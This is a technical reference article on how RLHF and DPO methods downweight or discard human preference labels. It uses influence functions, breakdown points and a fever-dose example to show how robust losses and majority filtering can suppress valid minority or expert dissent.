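# Learned downweighting of human feedback and the risk of discarding valid dissent

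## How human feedback is combined and where weights enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of what the models write. Developers apply it after a model has learned to predict text, to make its answers more helpful or less harmful in ways that nobody knows how to express as a formula. The people who give these judgments, called annotators, usually choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. A preference label records one such choice.

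Annotators make mistakes, and they also disagree. Some recent training methods therefore learn how much weight to give each annotator or label, and give less to those they predict are noise. This is called downweighting, and a weight of zero amounts to removal. Downweighting keeps bad labels from degrading a model, but it can also suppress dissent, meaning labels that differ from what most annotators, or the model in training, would choose. Some dissenters are right, and some hold values that the majority does not share.

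Suppose five annotators compare two answers to a parent's question about fever medicine. Answer A is fluent and reassuring, while answer B is clumsy. Four annotators choose A, but the fifth notices that the dose in A would be dangerous for a child and chooses B. The effect of the fifth label depends on how the developers combine all five.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers often buy preference labels from specialist firms, which deliver them in weekly batches. Others collect labels from users by showing them two responses in a chat application and asking which is better. Annotators often use a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers may reduce to a binary label for training. The label is relative, so the preferred response may also be wrong, but less so than the other. Outsiders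 know little about how the leading companies do this, and they don't know the mix of human and AI-generated labels behind the latest models.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, is one of the better documented collections, with more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second response much better) and justified their ratings in a sentence or two.

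To turn such choices into a training signal, developers usually adopt the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give even odds, and if A's score is higher by log 4, about 1.39, A is preferred four times in five. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons can determine only the gaps between scores, not the scores themselves.

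A reward model is a network that learns to produce these scores. For each label, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is small when the network scores the chosen response well above the other. Training minimises the average over all labels. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly, under a penalty for straying too far from a reference model, normally the version it started from.

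Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model $\pi$ directly on the labels, with the loss $-\log \sigma(g)$, where

$$g = \beta\,\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $h(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of response $y$ above its value under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The margin $g$ is the model's log-odds for the annotator's recorded choice, so $\sigma(g)$ is the probability the model assigns to that choice. The margin is positive when the model's preference matches the annotator's and negative when the two conflict.

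Suppose the five votes in the medicine example count equally, and let $\Delta$ be the score of A minus the score of B. If the developers train on all five labels, the total loss is $-4\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = 4/5$, at a gap of log 4. The fifth annotator's label narrows the gap, but A still scores higher. If the developers instead take a majority vote first and train on the one resulting label, the fifth annotator's label has no effect, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object to majority voting in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* because a 3–2 vote then has the same effect on training as a 5–0 vote.

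Even the narrower gap protects the parent very little. In Rafailov and colleagues' solution, the ideal trained model multiplies its starting odds of writing A rather than B by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of log 4 produced by an 80–20 split among annotators multiplies those odds by $4^{10}$, about a million. The model therefore does not give the safe answer one time in five, even though one in five annotators preferred it.

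### Four places where a label can lose weight

Developers weight people before training starts by choosing who labels and whom to drop. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for scientific questions and work experience in software for code. OpenAI says it selected annotators for agreement with its researchers' judgments. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) singles out this practice as a clear selection effect. If the project had hired five pharmacists for the fever question, the vote might have had the opposite result.

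Filtering can also remove individual labels after collection. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues keep the three annotations that agree most and average them. Suppose the four annotators who like A give −2, −2, −2 and −1, and the fifth, alarmed, gives 3. The rule keeps the three −2s, so the comparison enters the dataset as a clear and apparently unanimous win for the dangerous answer. Averaging all five scores would have given −0.8, which rounds to "slightly better". Wang and colleagues also discard the whole comparison if the three remaining scores differ by more than two steps, or if any annotator marks "neither response is valid". The fifth annotator could therefore have kept the pair out of training by rejecting both answers, but because they correctly picked the safer one, only their label is discarded. The outlier rule does not consider the written justification, where the word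 "overdose" might have appeared.

A gentler approach keeps every annotator and gives each a reliability score, which estimates how often that person gives the right label and is usually inferred from agreement with others. Huang and colleagues estimate the scores and the presumed true preferences together. In a simplified version with two options, neither favoured in advance, an annotator who is right with probability $p$ multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by $p/(1-p)$. If the four are right 60 per cent of the time on such questions, their joint odds for A are $1.5^4$, about 5 to 1, and a fifth annotator who disagrees outweighs them if right more than about 84 per cent of the time. Reliability weights can therefore select the safe answer, which neither equal votes nor the outlier rule could do.

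Reliability scores can also make matters worse. An annotator who often notices what colleagues miss will often disagree with them, and these disagreements count as errors when the score is based on agreement. Huang and colleagues also use the scores to set how strongly each comparison affects training. They multiply its effect by one minus the entropy of the weighted vote, which is 1 for full consensus and 0 for an even split. With five equal scores, the medicine comparison gets 0.28. If the four have a reliability of 0.8 and the fifth has 0.5, it gets 0.43. Discounting the dissenter makes the vote look more unanimous, so the comparison pushes the model more strongly towards the wrong answer.

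Weights can attach to examples rather than people. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, minimise a weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$, where $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ is the ordinary loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $z_i$. They adjust the weights $w_i$ until the trained model does well on a small, trusted set of comparisons. They can also fit a rule that computes a weight from an example's features, so that labels collected later can be weighted without refitting. In the medicine case, the weights would depend heavily on who assembled the trusted set. A set labelled by physicians would tend to raise the fifth label's weight, while one labelled by people like the other four labellers would tend to lower it.

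*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses the model's own margin to judge each label, without a trusted set. A label with weight 1 trains the model as in DPO, a label with weight ½ carries no information, and a label with weight 0 counts in reverse instead of being removed. If the model favours A strongly enough, the fifth annotator's vote for B becomes another vote for A. The method assumes that most comparisons are reliable, which may well be true of a dataset as a whole but false for questions about doses.

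The last place where weights can enter is the loss function, which can shrink the effect of some labels even if nobody has set a weight. Plain DPO scales each label's effect on the model by $\sigma(-g)$, where $\sigma(g)$ is the probability the model gives that label. A label the model gives a 2 per cent chance is scaled by 0.98, and one it gives a 98 per cent chance by 0.02. Labels that contradict the model therefore count most, which is why flipped labels (choices recorded in the wrong direction) do so much harm and why a lone correct annotator has some leverage. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) changes the loss to multiply this factor by a power of $\sigma(g)$, so a label's effect falls towards zero the more confidently the model contradicts it.

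### Four sources of a contrary label

The fifth label would look the same in the dataset if the annotator had clicked B without reading. Most downweighting methods are designed for slips and spam, which can be discarded without losing anything of value. Casper and colleagues list fatigue, boredom and payment per item, which rewards haste, as causes, and note that some workers now pass the task to a chatbot. The training data of Driss and colleagues include 10,000 examples that Arena, a public site where users compare models, had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users.

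Other annotators read carefully but have no settled opinion to report. Survey researchers have known about this since the 1960s. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for it in feedback data by finding cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with many models, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

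Inconsistent answers don't always average out as random error, so removing them can shift the result in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, and that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. They leave open whether a model trained on the filtered data would be better.

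A contrary label may also express a difference in values. For example, two annotators may consistently disagree about whether a medical answer should be blunt or kind. Or the label may be a correct judgment that most annotators missed, as in the medicine case. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They add that mistakes can be correlated across annotators, and that people can approve a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

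Evidence from medicine suggests that the four-to-one vote is plausible, but not that it is typical. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had 300 non-experts rate answers by doctors and by a language model. In the later version of the study, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, the non-experts rated AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate about the same, on average, as the doctors' answers. A much smaller study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), with ten laypeople and five physicians, found that the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate were harder for the laypeople to understand. However, participants in *But it sounded confident* often recognised inaccurate medical advice, and inaccuracy lowered their trust more than anything else the researchers varied. Lay annotators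 can notice medical errors, but a majority of them can't be relied on to do so.

Valid dissent covers the last two sources. A dissenting label is valid on a matter of fact if it is correct, and on a matter of value if it expresses a settled view, whether or not anyone else shares it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) links this difference to the annotators' role. If annotators only extend the developers' own judgment to new cases, the developers may overrule any label they dislike, and dissent carries no authority of its own. If annotators provide evidence about facts, their expertise matters and agreement among them is a sensible check. If they speak for a population, the developers need a representative group, and high agreement no longer indicates quality.

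These cases therefore need different tests. For the dose, the developers need evidence from outside the vote, such as a dosing table or a pharmacist. Asking the five again would not help, since the four would probably be swayed by the same prose again. The classical argument for majorities does not help either, because it requires voters who err independently and are right more often than not.

If both doses were safe and the fifth annotator preferred plainer writing, the vote would still be four to one, but a pharmacist's expertise would not help settle it. It would help to ask the same person again later, in different words, and see whether the answer holds. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass this test while answering a different question from the other annotators. If the preference is real and the five annotators are a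 fair sample, the gap of log 4, which was misleading about the dose, now accurately reflects what people want.

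## Influence functions and the labels a robust loss ignores

Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied estimators that discount surprising data, mostly for use with measurements. Their main tool is the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced in his 1968 doctoral thesis. It gives the rate at which an estimate changes as a small amount of data is added at one value.

### The mean, the Huber estimator and Tukey's biweight

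Let $T(F)$ be the estimate that a method produces from data with distribution $F$. Replace a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data with points that all have the value $x$, and write $\delta_x$ for the distribution that puts all its probability on $x$. The influence function is the derivative of the estimate as this replacement begins:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

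If the method is the mean and the original mean is $\mu$, the new estimate is $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon x$, so the influence of $x$ is $x - \mu$. This grows without limit as $x$ moves away from $\mu$, so statisticians say the mean has unbounded influence.

Suppose a nurse takes a child's temperature five times and writes down 37.9, 38.0, 38.0, 38.1 and 83.0, having swapped two digits in the last reading. The mean is 47.0. If the nurse had also left out the decimal point and written 830, the mean would have been 196.4.

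The mean belongs to a family of estimators that find the value $\theta$ at which the readings' pulls cancel, $\sum_i \psi(x_i - \theta) = 0$. Here $\psi(u)$ is the pull of a reading at distance $u$ from the estimate, and the influence function is proportional to $\psi$. For the mean, $\psi(u) = u$. In 1964, Peter Huber proposed keeping this rule up to a threshold $k$ and holding the pull constant beyond it, which gives the estimator bounded influence. With $k = 0.5$, the Huber estimator gives 38.125 for the five temperatures, whether the last one reads 83 or 830. The bad reading still shifts the result by an eighth of a degree.

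John Tukey's biweight goes further. Its pull is $\psi(u) = u\,(1 - u^2/c^2)^2$ for distances up to $c$ and zero beyond, so it first rises with distance and then falls back to zero. Estimators with this property are called redescending. With $c = 1$ the biweight gives 38.0, the same answer as without the nurse's fifth number.

However, a redescending estimator ignores surprising readings even when they are correct. Similarly, automatic screening once rejected early measurements of the Antarctic ozone hole as outliers. The equation for $\theta$ can also have several solutions. For the five temperatures, 83.0 is a solution because the four good readings are all out of range from there and have no influence, so a search that starts near 83 will stay there.

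The influence function describes how a vanishingly small amount of bad data affects an estimator. The breakdown point is a separate property that measures how large a share of bad data the estimator can withstand.

### Why surprising labels pull hardest in DPO

When training minimises an average loss, the influence of one data point is the gradient of its loss at the fitted parameters, multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every point, so labels under one loss can be compared through their gradients. The same derivative can also estimate a label's effect on a trusted validation set. In the losses below, each label's gradient is the gradient of its margin $g$ times a weight. With the loss's settings fixed, this weight depends only on $q = \sigma(g)$, the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, except that one loss also has a scale factor shared by all labels.

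In DPO the weight is $1-q$, the factor $\sigma(-g)$ described earlier, which never exceeds 1. If the gradient of the margin is also bounded, as Fujisawa and colleagues assume, DPO behaves like the Huber estimator, where the most surprising labels have the most influence but that influence is bounded. They also analyse IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, whose weight keeps growing with the conflict, as it does for the mean.

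Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, call DPO's weighting aggressive because of the force it gives to wrong labels. The same weighting also preserves a minority's share. Suppose a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer A on some question, and let $q_A$ be the model's probability for A, which can take any value. Labels for A pull $q_A$ up with total force $p(1-q_A)$, and labels for B pull it down with total force $(1-p)q_A$. As the model moves towards the majority, each majority label exerts less force and each minority label exerts more, until the two sides balance at $q_A = p$. In the medicine example they balance at 0.8, which corresponds to the same gap of log 4 as before.

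### Conservative and robust DPO

One way to make DPO more resistant to mistakes is to assume that some fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped at random and to build that rate into the loss. Write $\ell(g) = -\log\sigma(g)$ for the ordinary DPO loss, so that $\ell(-g)$ is the loss if the label had gone the other way. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

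$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-g).$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that this loss is biased. They subtract the second term and rescale:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random flips at rate $\varepsilon$, this robust DPO loss equals the DPO loss on the clean label. (Fujisawa and colleagues print conservative DPO with the minus sign too, which would make the two losses the same up to a constant. The slip does not affect their conclusion about it.)

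The two corrections move the result in opposite directions. If the developers assume that one label in ten is flipped, the four-to-one vote on the medicine question leads to a probability for answer A of 0.74 under conservative DPO and 0.875 under robust DPO. Robust DPO estimates the share before the flips, because a true share of 0.875 would appear as 0.8 after 10 per cent of labels were flipped at random. Conservative DPO in effect adds a second round of flips to the data, which makes the model less certain.

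Robust DPO settles at $(p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which depends on the assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$. If four of five annotators agree, so that $p$ is 0.8, and the developers set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, the formula gives 1, and the loss treats the fifth annotator's dissent entirely as an accidental flip. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the flip rate is known, but tune it by cross-validation in practice. Their bound on the trained model's error grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.25 at a flip rate of 0.1 and 5 at 0.4.

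Their theory also assumes the same flip rate for every comparison, although lay annotators probably make more mistakes when comparing responses about drug doses than when comparing greetings. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues instead let the rate depend on the comparison.

Neither correction makes the loss redescending. The gradient weight is $1-\varepsilon-q$ for conservative DPO and $1-q+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for robust DPO, and neither goes to zero as $q$ does. Robust DPO gives a contradicted label slightly more weight than plain DPO does, but it adds the same constant to every label's weight, so the weights of labels that agree with the model increase by the largest proportion.

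### Dr. DPO and a disputed theorem

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid having to assume a flip rate. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

$$-\beta' \log\Big(\text{average of } q^{1/\beta'} \text{ over the dataset}\Big).$$

The weight on a label is then $q^{1/\beta'}(1-q)$ divided by that same average. Labels that have a low probability under the model lose weight, and they lose more when $\beta'$ is small. Wu and colleagues describe $\beta' = 0.5$ as a conservative setting and $\beta' = 2$ as a risk-tolerant one.

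The name stands for "distributionally robustifying", which may mislead readers who know distributionally robust optimisation as a way to protect small groups. That technique usually trains the model against the least favourable reweighting of the data, so examples that the model fits badly gain weight. Wu and colleagues also present their method as a worst-case approach, but their formula uses the most favourable reweighting, the one that maximises the log-likelihood, so badly fitted examples lose weight.

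Fujisawa and colleagues call a loss on preference data redescending if the influence of a flipped label goes to zero as the model's score for the rejected response grows without limit. They state a theorem that none of the five losses described so far (DPO, IPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO) is redescending. The weights above confirm this for the first four.

The proof has a gap for Dr. DPO. It divides $q^{1/\beta'}$ by an average over only the flipped labels, so when all of these become improbable, the numerator and denominator shrink together and the weight does not go to zero. Wu and colleagues' formula averages over the whole dataset, where most labels keep a moderate probability. Under this formula the denominator stays roughly constant, so the weight goes to zero and Dr. DPO is redescending. In practice the average runs over a small batch of labels, and with a batch of one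 the method reduces to plain DPO.

### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues designed their own method, Hölder-DPO, to be redescending. They start from the fact that DPO minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the distribution of labels and the model's probabilities. This measure is sensitive to contamination, because a label that the model considers nearly impossible incurs an enormous loss. They replace it with a family of divergences that contains a setting $\gamma$, and in practice use one member of the family, the density-power divergence. In their influence formula a flipped label has the weight

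$$q^{\gamma}(1-q).$$

This is the same weight as Dr. DPO's, up to a constant, with $\gamma = 1/\beta'$.

Liang and colleagues' ROPO gives each label a weight proportional to $(1-q)(1+\alpha q)$, with $\alpha$ at least 1, scaled so that the largest weight is 1. Under strong conflict, the weight falls to a floor above zero. However, ROPO also removes a fixed share of the labels, those with the highest losses, between rounds of training, so a label that keeps some weight in the loss may still be discarded.

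| Loss | g = −4 | g = −2 | g = 0 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| ROPO, α = 10 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.0003 | 0.013 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The useful comparisons are within rows, because a different learning rate would change each row's scale. A label at $g = -4$, where $q$ is about 0.018, counts about twice as much as a label at $g = 0$, where $q$ is 0.5, under DPO, but only about one four-hundredth as much under Hölder-DPO. At $\gamma = 2$, the labels with the most influence are those the model gives a probability of two thirds.

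Each of these losses gives the same weight to any two labels with the same margin. It therefore treats a careless click and a pharmacist's objection to a dose identically if the model assigns both the same low probability.

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single tokens, the words or word fragments that make up a model's text. The method ranks the model's probabilities for all tokens in a batch and reduces the weight at positions where the rejected response's token ranks far above the chosen one's. The aim is to avoid downweighting the sound parts of a response that contains one error. For the medicine question, this could downweight the fifth annotator's choice of a clumsy answer over a fluent one, because language models tend to give fluent text a higher probability at most positions.

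### Tail contamination and a 60–40 split

Hölder-DPO's theory assumes what Fujisawa and colleagues call tail contamination. This means that the model can reproduce the true distribution of labels exactly and that, under that true model, flipped labels are so improbable that the average of $q^\gamma$ over them is close to zero.

The second part is reasonable for questions on which nearly everyone agrees. If 98 per cent of people prefer A, then at $\gamma = 2$ the average of $q^2$ is about 0.02 for flipped labels and 0.94 for sincere ones. If only 60 per cent prefer A, the averages are 0.24 and 0.28, and no function of $q$ can separate the two kinds of label well.

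Liang and colleagues expect human preferences to be "soft", with probabilities well away from 0 and 1. In their example, the better answer has 60 per cent support and 30 per cent of labels are flipped. DPO's loss is sure to be higher for a flipped label than for a clean one only when the partly trained model is within four percentage points of its final probability.

The following derivation, which is this reference's own, shows how Hölder-DPO treats a question on which people truly split 60–40 and no label is flipped. One comparison has many labels, a share $p$ of them for A, and the model's probability $q$ for A takes whatever value minimises the loss.

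The full density-power divergence for this comparison is, up to a constant,

$$S(q) = -(1+\gamma)\big[p\,q^\gamma + (1-p)(1-q)^\gamma\big] + \gamma\big[q^{1+\gamma} + (1-q)^{1+\gamma}\big],$$

and its derivative simplifies to

$$S'(q) = \gamma(1+\gamma)\,(q-p)\,\big[q^{\gamma-1} + (1-q)^{\gamma-1}\big].$$

The last bracket is always positive, so the only minimum is at $q = p$. For a 60–40 split, the full divergence gives 0.6 at every positive $\gamma$, just as DPO does.

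Fujisawa and colleagues do not train with the full divergence. Its second term is a sum over all possible data, which they consider intractable, so they replace it with an average over the labels in the dataset. They describe this as a coarse approximation and list it among the paper's limitations. The loss for one label becomes

$$-(1+\gamma)\,q^{\gamma} + \gamma\,q^{1+\gamma},$$

where $q$ is again the probability of the recorded choice. The gradient weight is now proportional to $q^\gamma(1-q)^2$, with an extra factor of $1-q$ compared with the influence formula. For the single comparison, the pulls from the two sides balance where

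$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(2-\gamma)}, \qquad \gamma < 2.$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the exponent is 1 and the loss recovers the true 0.6. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the loss understates the majority, giving 0.57 at $\gamma = 0.5$. At $\gamma = 1.5$ it squares the odds and gives 0.69. The difference is much larger in the language model's odds of writing A rather than B. With $\beta = 0.1$, a fitted probability of 0.6 multiplies the model's starting odds by about 58, and 0.69 multiplies them by about 3,300.

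Fujisawa and colleagues' experiments use $\gamma = 2$ by default, and at this setting there is no balance point. The weight $q^2(1-q)^2$ stays the same when $q$ and $1-q$ are swapped, so a label for A has the same influence as a label for B throughout training. The six labels therefore outweigh the four at every value of $q$, and training drives $q$ towards 1. The minority disappears from the fitted preference, much as if the developers had taken a majority vote first. The same happens with the four-to-one vote on the medicine question, and would happen with a 51 to 49 split.

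When $\gamma$ is above 2, the loss has two local minima, at 0 and at 1, and the result depends on where training starts, as it did for the temperature readings. With a 60–40 split and $\gamma = 3$, the model ends with A if $q$ starts above 0.4 and with B, the minority's choice, if it starts below. DPO-style training begins at $q = 0.5$, because the model is still identical to the reference model, and this favours the majority. But if similar comparisons elsewhere in the dataset have already pushed $q$ below 0.4, the model ends with B even though 60 per cent chose A.

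Real training is less extreme than this calculation. A language model cannot fit each comparison independently, because all of them share the same parameters, and training stops long before any probability reaches 1. Most datasets also have only a few labels per comparison, so what matters is how labels split across comparisons that the model treats as alike, such as those between blunt and gentle medical answers. The calculation shows which way the loss pushes the model's predictions for such a group.

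Other losses in this section also exaggerate majorities. In the same 60–40 case, Dr. DPO settles at 0.69 with $\beta' = 2$ and moves to 1 with $\beta' = 1$. ROPO's loss, before any filtering, settles at 0.85 with $\alpha = 10$.

A redescending loss can avoid this defect. A comparison of two fixed responses has only two possible labels, so the sum that Fujisawa and colleagues replace has only two terms per comparison, and a developer could compute both. At $\gamma = 2$ the weight would then be proportional to $q(1-q)^2$. It still falls to zero for very improbable labels, but more slowly, and is about 0.017 at $g = -4$. This weight keeps the 60–40 split at 0.6. *DPO-PRO* addresses overconfidence more directly, by penalizing it when the preference signal is weak.

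The distortion also carries over into finding bad labels, the purpose for which Fujisawa and colleagues chose this divergence. They estimate the contamination rate as

$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{avg}(q)\,\operatorname{avg}(q^\gamma)}{\operatorname{avg}(q^{1+\gamma})},$$

with averages over all recorded labels, and then flag that fraction of the labels, starting with the least probable. Suppose every question in a dataset splits 60–40 and no label is flipped. A model that had learned the correct probabilities would give an estimate of about 6 per cent at $\gamma = 2$. A model that training had driven to certainty would give 40 per cent. In both cases every flagged label would be a sincere minority vote.

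Fujisawa and colleagues report accurate detection in several experiments where labels were flipped deliberately, so the wrong ones were known. In the 60–40 case, the same procedure mistakes valid labels for errors, because it counts a label as contamination when the model gives it a low probability. Zhu and colleagues make a similar assumption in one of their definitions of noise, which treats the response with the higher true score as correct and any label for the other response as flipped. With their uncertainty parameter set to 1, the assumed flip rate is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing the lower-scored response. On a 60–40 question, this definition counts the entire 40 per cent as noise before training begins.

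## Breakdown points and the assumption that the majority is right

An estimator that resists one bad value can still fail when there are many, and the breakdown point measures how many it takes. Hampel introduced it in the same thesis as the influence function. In 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a version for finite samples, which *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) restates. If an adversary can replace any $k$ of the $n$ values in a sample with whatever numbers they like, the finite-sample breakdown point is the smallest fraction $k/n$ at which they can push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value.

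### The mean, the median and the limit of one half

Suppose the nurse had recorded all five temperatures correctly, as 37.9, 38.0, 38.0, 38.0 and 38.1. An adversary who controls one reading can move the mean anywhere, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/5 here and $1/n$ in general. The median is the middle reading after sorting. If the adversary controls two readings, the median stays between 37.9 and 38.1 because three genuine readings remain. An adversary who controls three readings can move the median anywhere, so its breakdown point is 3/5 for this sample, and it approaches 1/2 as the sample grows.

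Some authors report the largest fraction of bad values that an estimator can withstand, which is 2/5 for the five temperatures. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) follows this convention and gives 0.4 for the median of ten values, whereas Donoho and Huber's definition gives 0.5. The difference approaches zero as the sample grows.

The Huber estimator also has a breakdown point of 1/2. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved this for every symmetric loss where a data point's pull on the estimate is bounded and never decreases with its distance from the estimate, and for some redescending losses.

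No translation-equivariant estimator of location does better in large samples. Translation equivariance means that adding 10 to every reading adds 10 to the estimate. The condition is needed because an estimator that ignores the data, such as one that always gives a patient's temperature as 37, can never break down. The exact upper limit on the breakdown point for $n$ readings is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, which Rousseeuw (2005) credits to Donoho in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*.

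A sample from Davies and Gather shows why there is a ceiling:

$$1.5,\quad 1.8,\quad 1.3,\quad 1.5+\lambda,\quad 1.8+\lambda,\quad 1.3+\lambda.$$

Suppose an equivariant estimator could tolerate the replacement of any three values out of six. Consider a sample with three small values and three that are larger by $\lambda$. If an adversary put in the large values, the estimate has to stay within some fixed distance of the small ones, however large $\lambda$ is. If the adversary instead put in the small values, the original sample lay $\lambda$ higher, and by equivariance the estimate has to stay within the same distance of the large values. Once $\lambda$ is big enough, no number is close to both, so no equivariant estimator can tolerate three replacements out of six.

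Prior knowledge can lift this limit. Davies and Gather point out that an estimator restricted to a known range of possible values can reach a breakdown point of 1. A nurse who knows that a living child's temperature lies between 25 and 45 degrees can confine the estimate to that range, so it cannot grow without bound. The estimate can still be wrong by several degrees, so the breakdown point is of little use for bounded quantities.

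Preference labels raise the same difficulty. The share of annotators who choose A stays between 0 and 1 no matter how the labels change. The Bradley–Terry gap is unbounded, and on a single comparison it can break down easily. The four-to-one vote on the fever question gives a gap of log 4, and changing the one dissenting label makes the best-fitting gap infinite. A more useful measure for a vote is the number of labels that must change before the other answer wins, which is two out of five for the fever question and 11 out of 100 for a 60–40 split.

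### Breakdown functions for rankings

Rankings cannot move arbitrarily far either. Four items have only 24 possible orders, and the order furthest from any given one is its exact reverse. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the single breakdown point with a breakdown function. For each distance $\delta$, this function gives the smallest share of the data that an adversary must alter to move the consensus ranking by at least $\delta$. The distance between two rankings is the share of item pairs they put in opposite order, so it is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones.

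They apply this to Kemeny's median, the ranking with the smallest average distance to the rankings that people gave. In one example with four items, altering less than 5 per cent of the data reverses more than half of the pairs. The median is much more robust when nearly everyone gives the same ranking. When all 24 orders are about equally common, a slight change to the data can reverse it completely. When people agree on everything except the order of two neighbouring items, a small attack can decide which of the two comes first.

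Their remedy is to allow ties. A procedure called Downward Merge starts from Kemeny's median and ties neighbouring items if, for every pair in the tied group, the share of people who prefer one to the other is within a threshold $\theta$ of one half. It has to choose among possible ties because an item can be close to two others that are not close to each other. In one of their examples, 52 per cent of people rank B above C and 51 per cent rank C above D, but 70 per cent rank B above D. With $\theta = 0.02$, B and C can tie, or C and D, but not all three. Downward Merge first makes the permitted tie with the largest difference, here B and C.

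In experiments with four items, the ties made the consensus much harder to move, with almost no loss of accuracy, whenever the data contained close pairs. They did not help when people agreed completely or not at all. Part of the improvement comes from how Goibert and colleagues measure damage, since an attack that only turns a tie into a strict order counts as no movement. At $\theta = 0.5$ the procedure ties everything, so no attack can change the result, but the result is useless. For data with minority views, a tie does show that people were divided, whereas a strict ranking shows only which side was larger. At $\theta = 0.05$, though, a 60–40 split would still appear as a clear win.

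A method can withstand much more contamination in a typical case than its worst-case figure suggests. In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of 3,000 voters ranking seven items. Between 1 and 45 per cent of the voters submitted the true order in reverse, and the rest submitted noisy versions of the true order. Borda's method, which sorts items by average rank, and Copeland's, which sorts them by pairwise majority wins minus losses, both withstood substantially more contamination than the worst-case bound guaranteed. The simulation was favourable in one respect, since all the honest voters reported the same underlying order.

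### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined how few votes must be removed to change which model ranks first on a public leaderboard. They used 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a comparison site now called Arena, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with one score per language model. Removing two votes, or 0.003 per cent, swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4.

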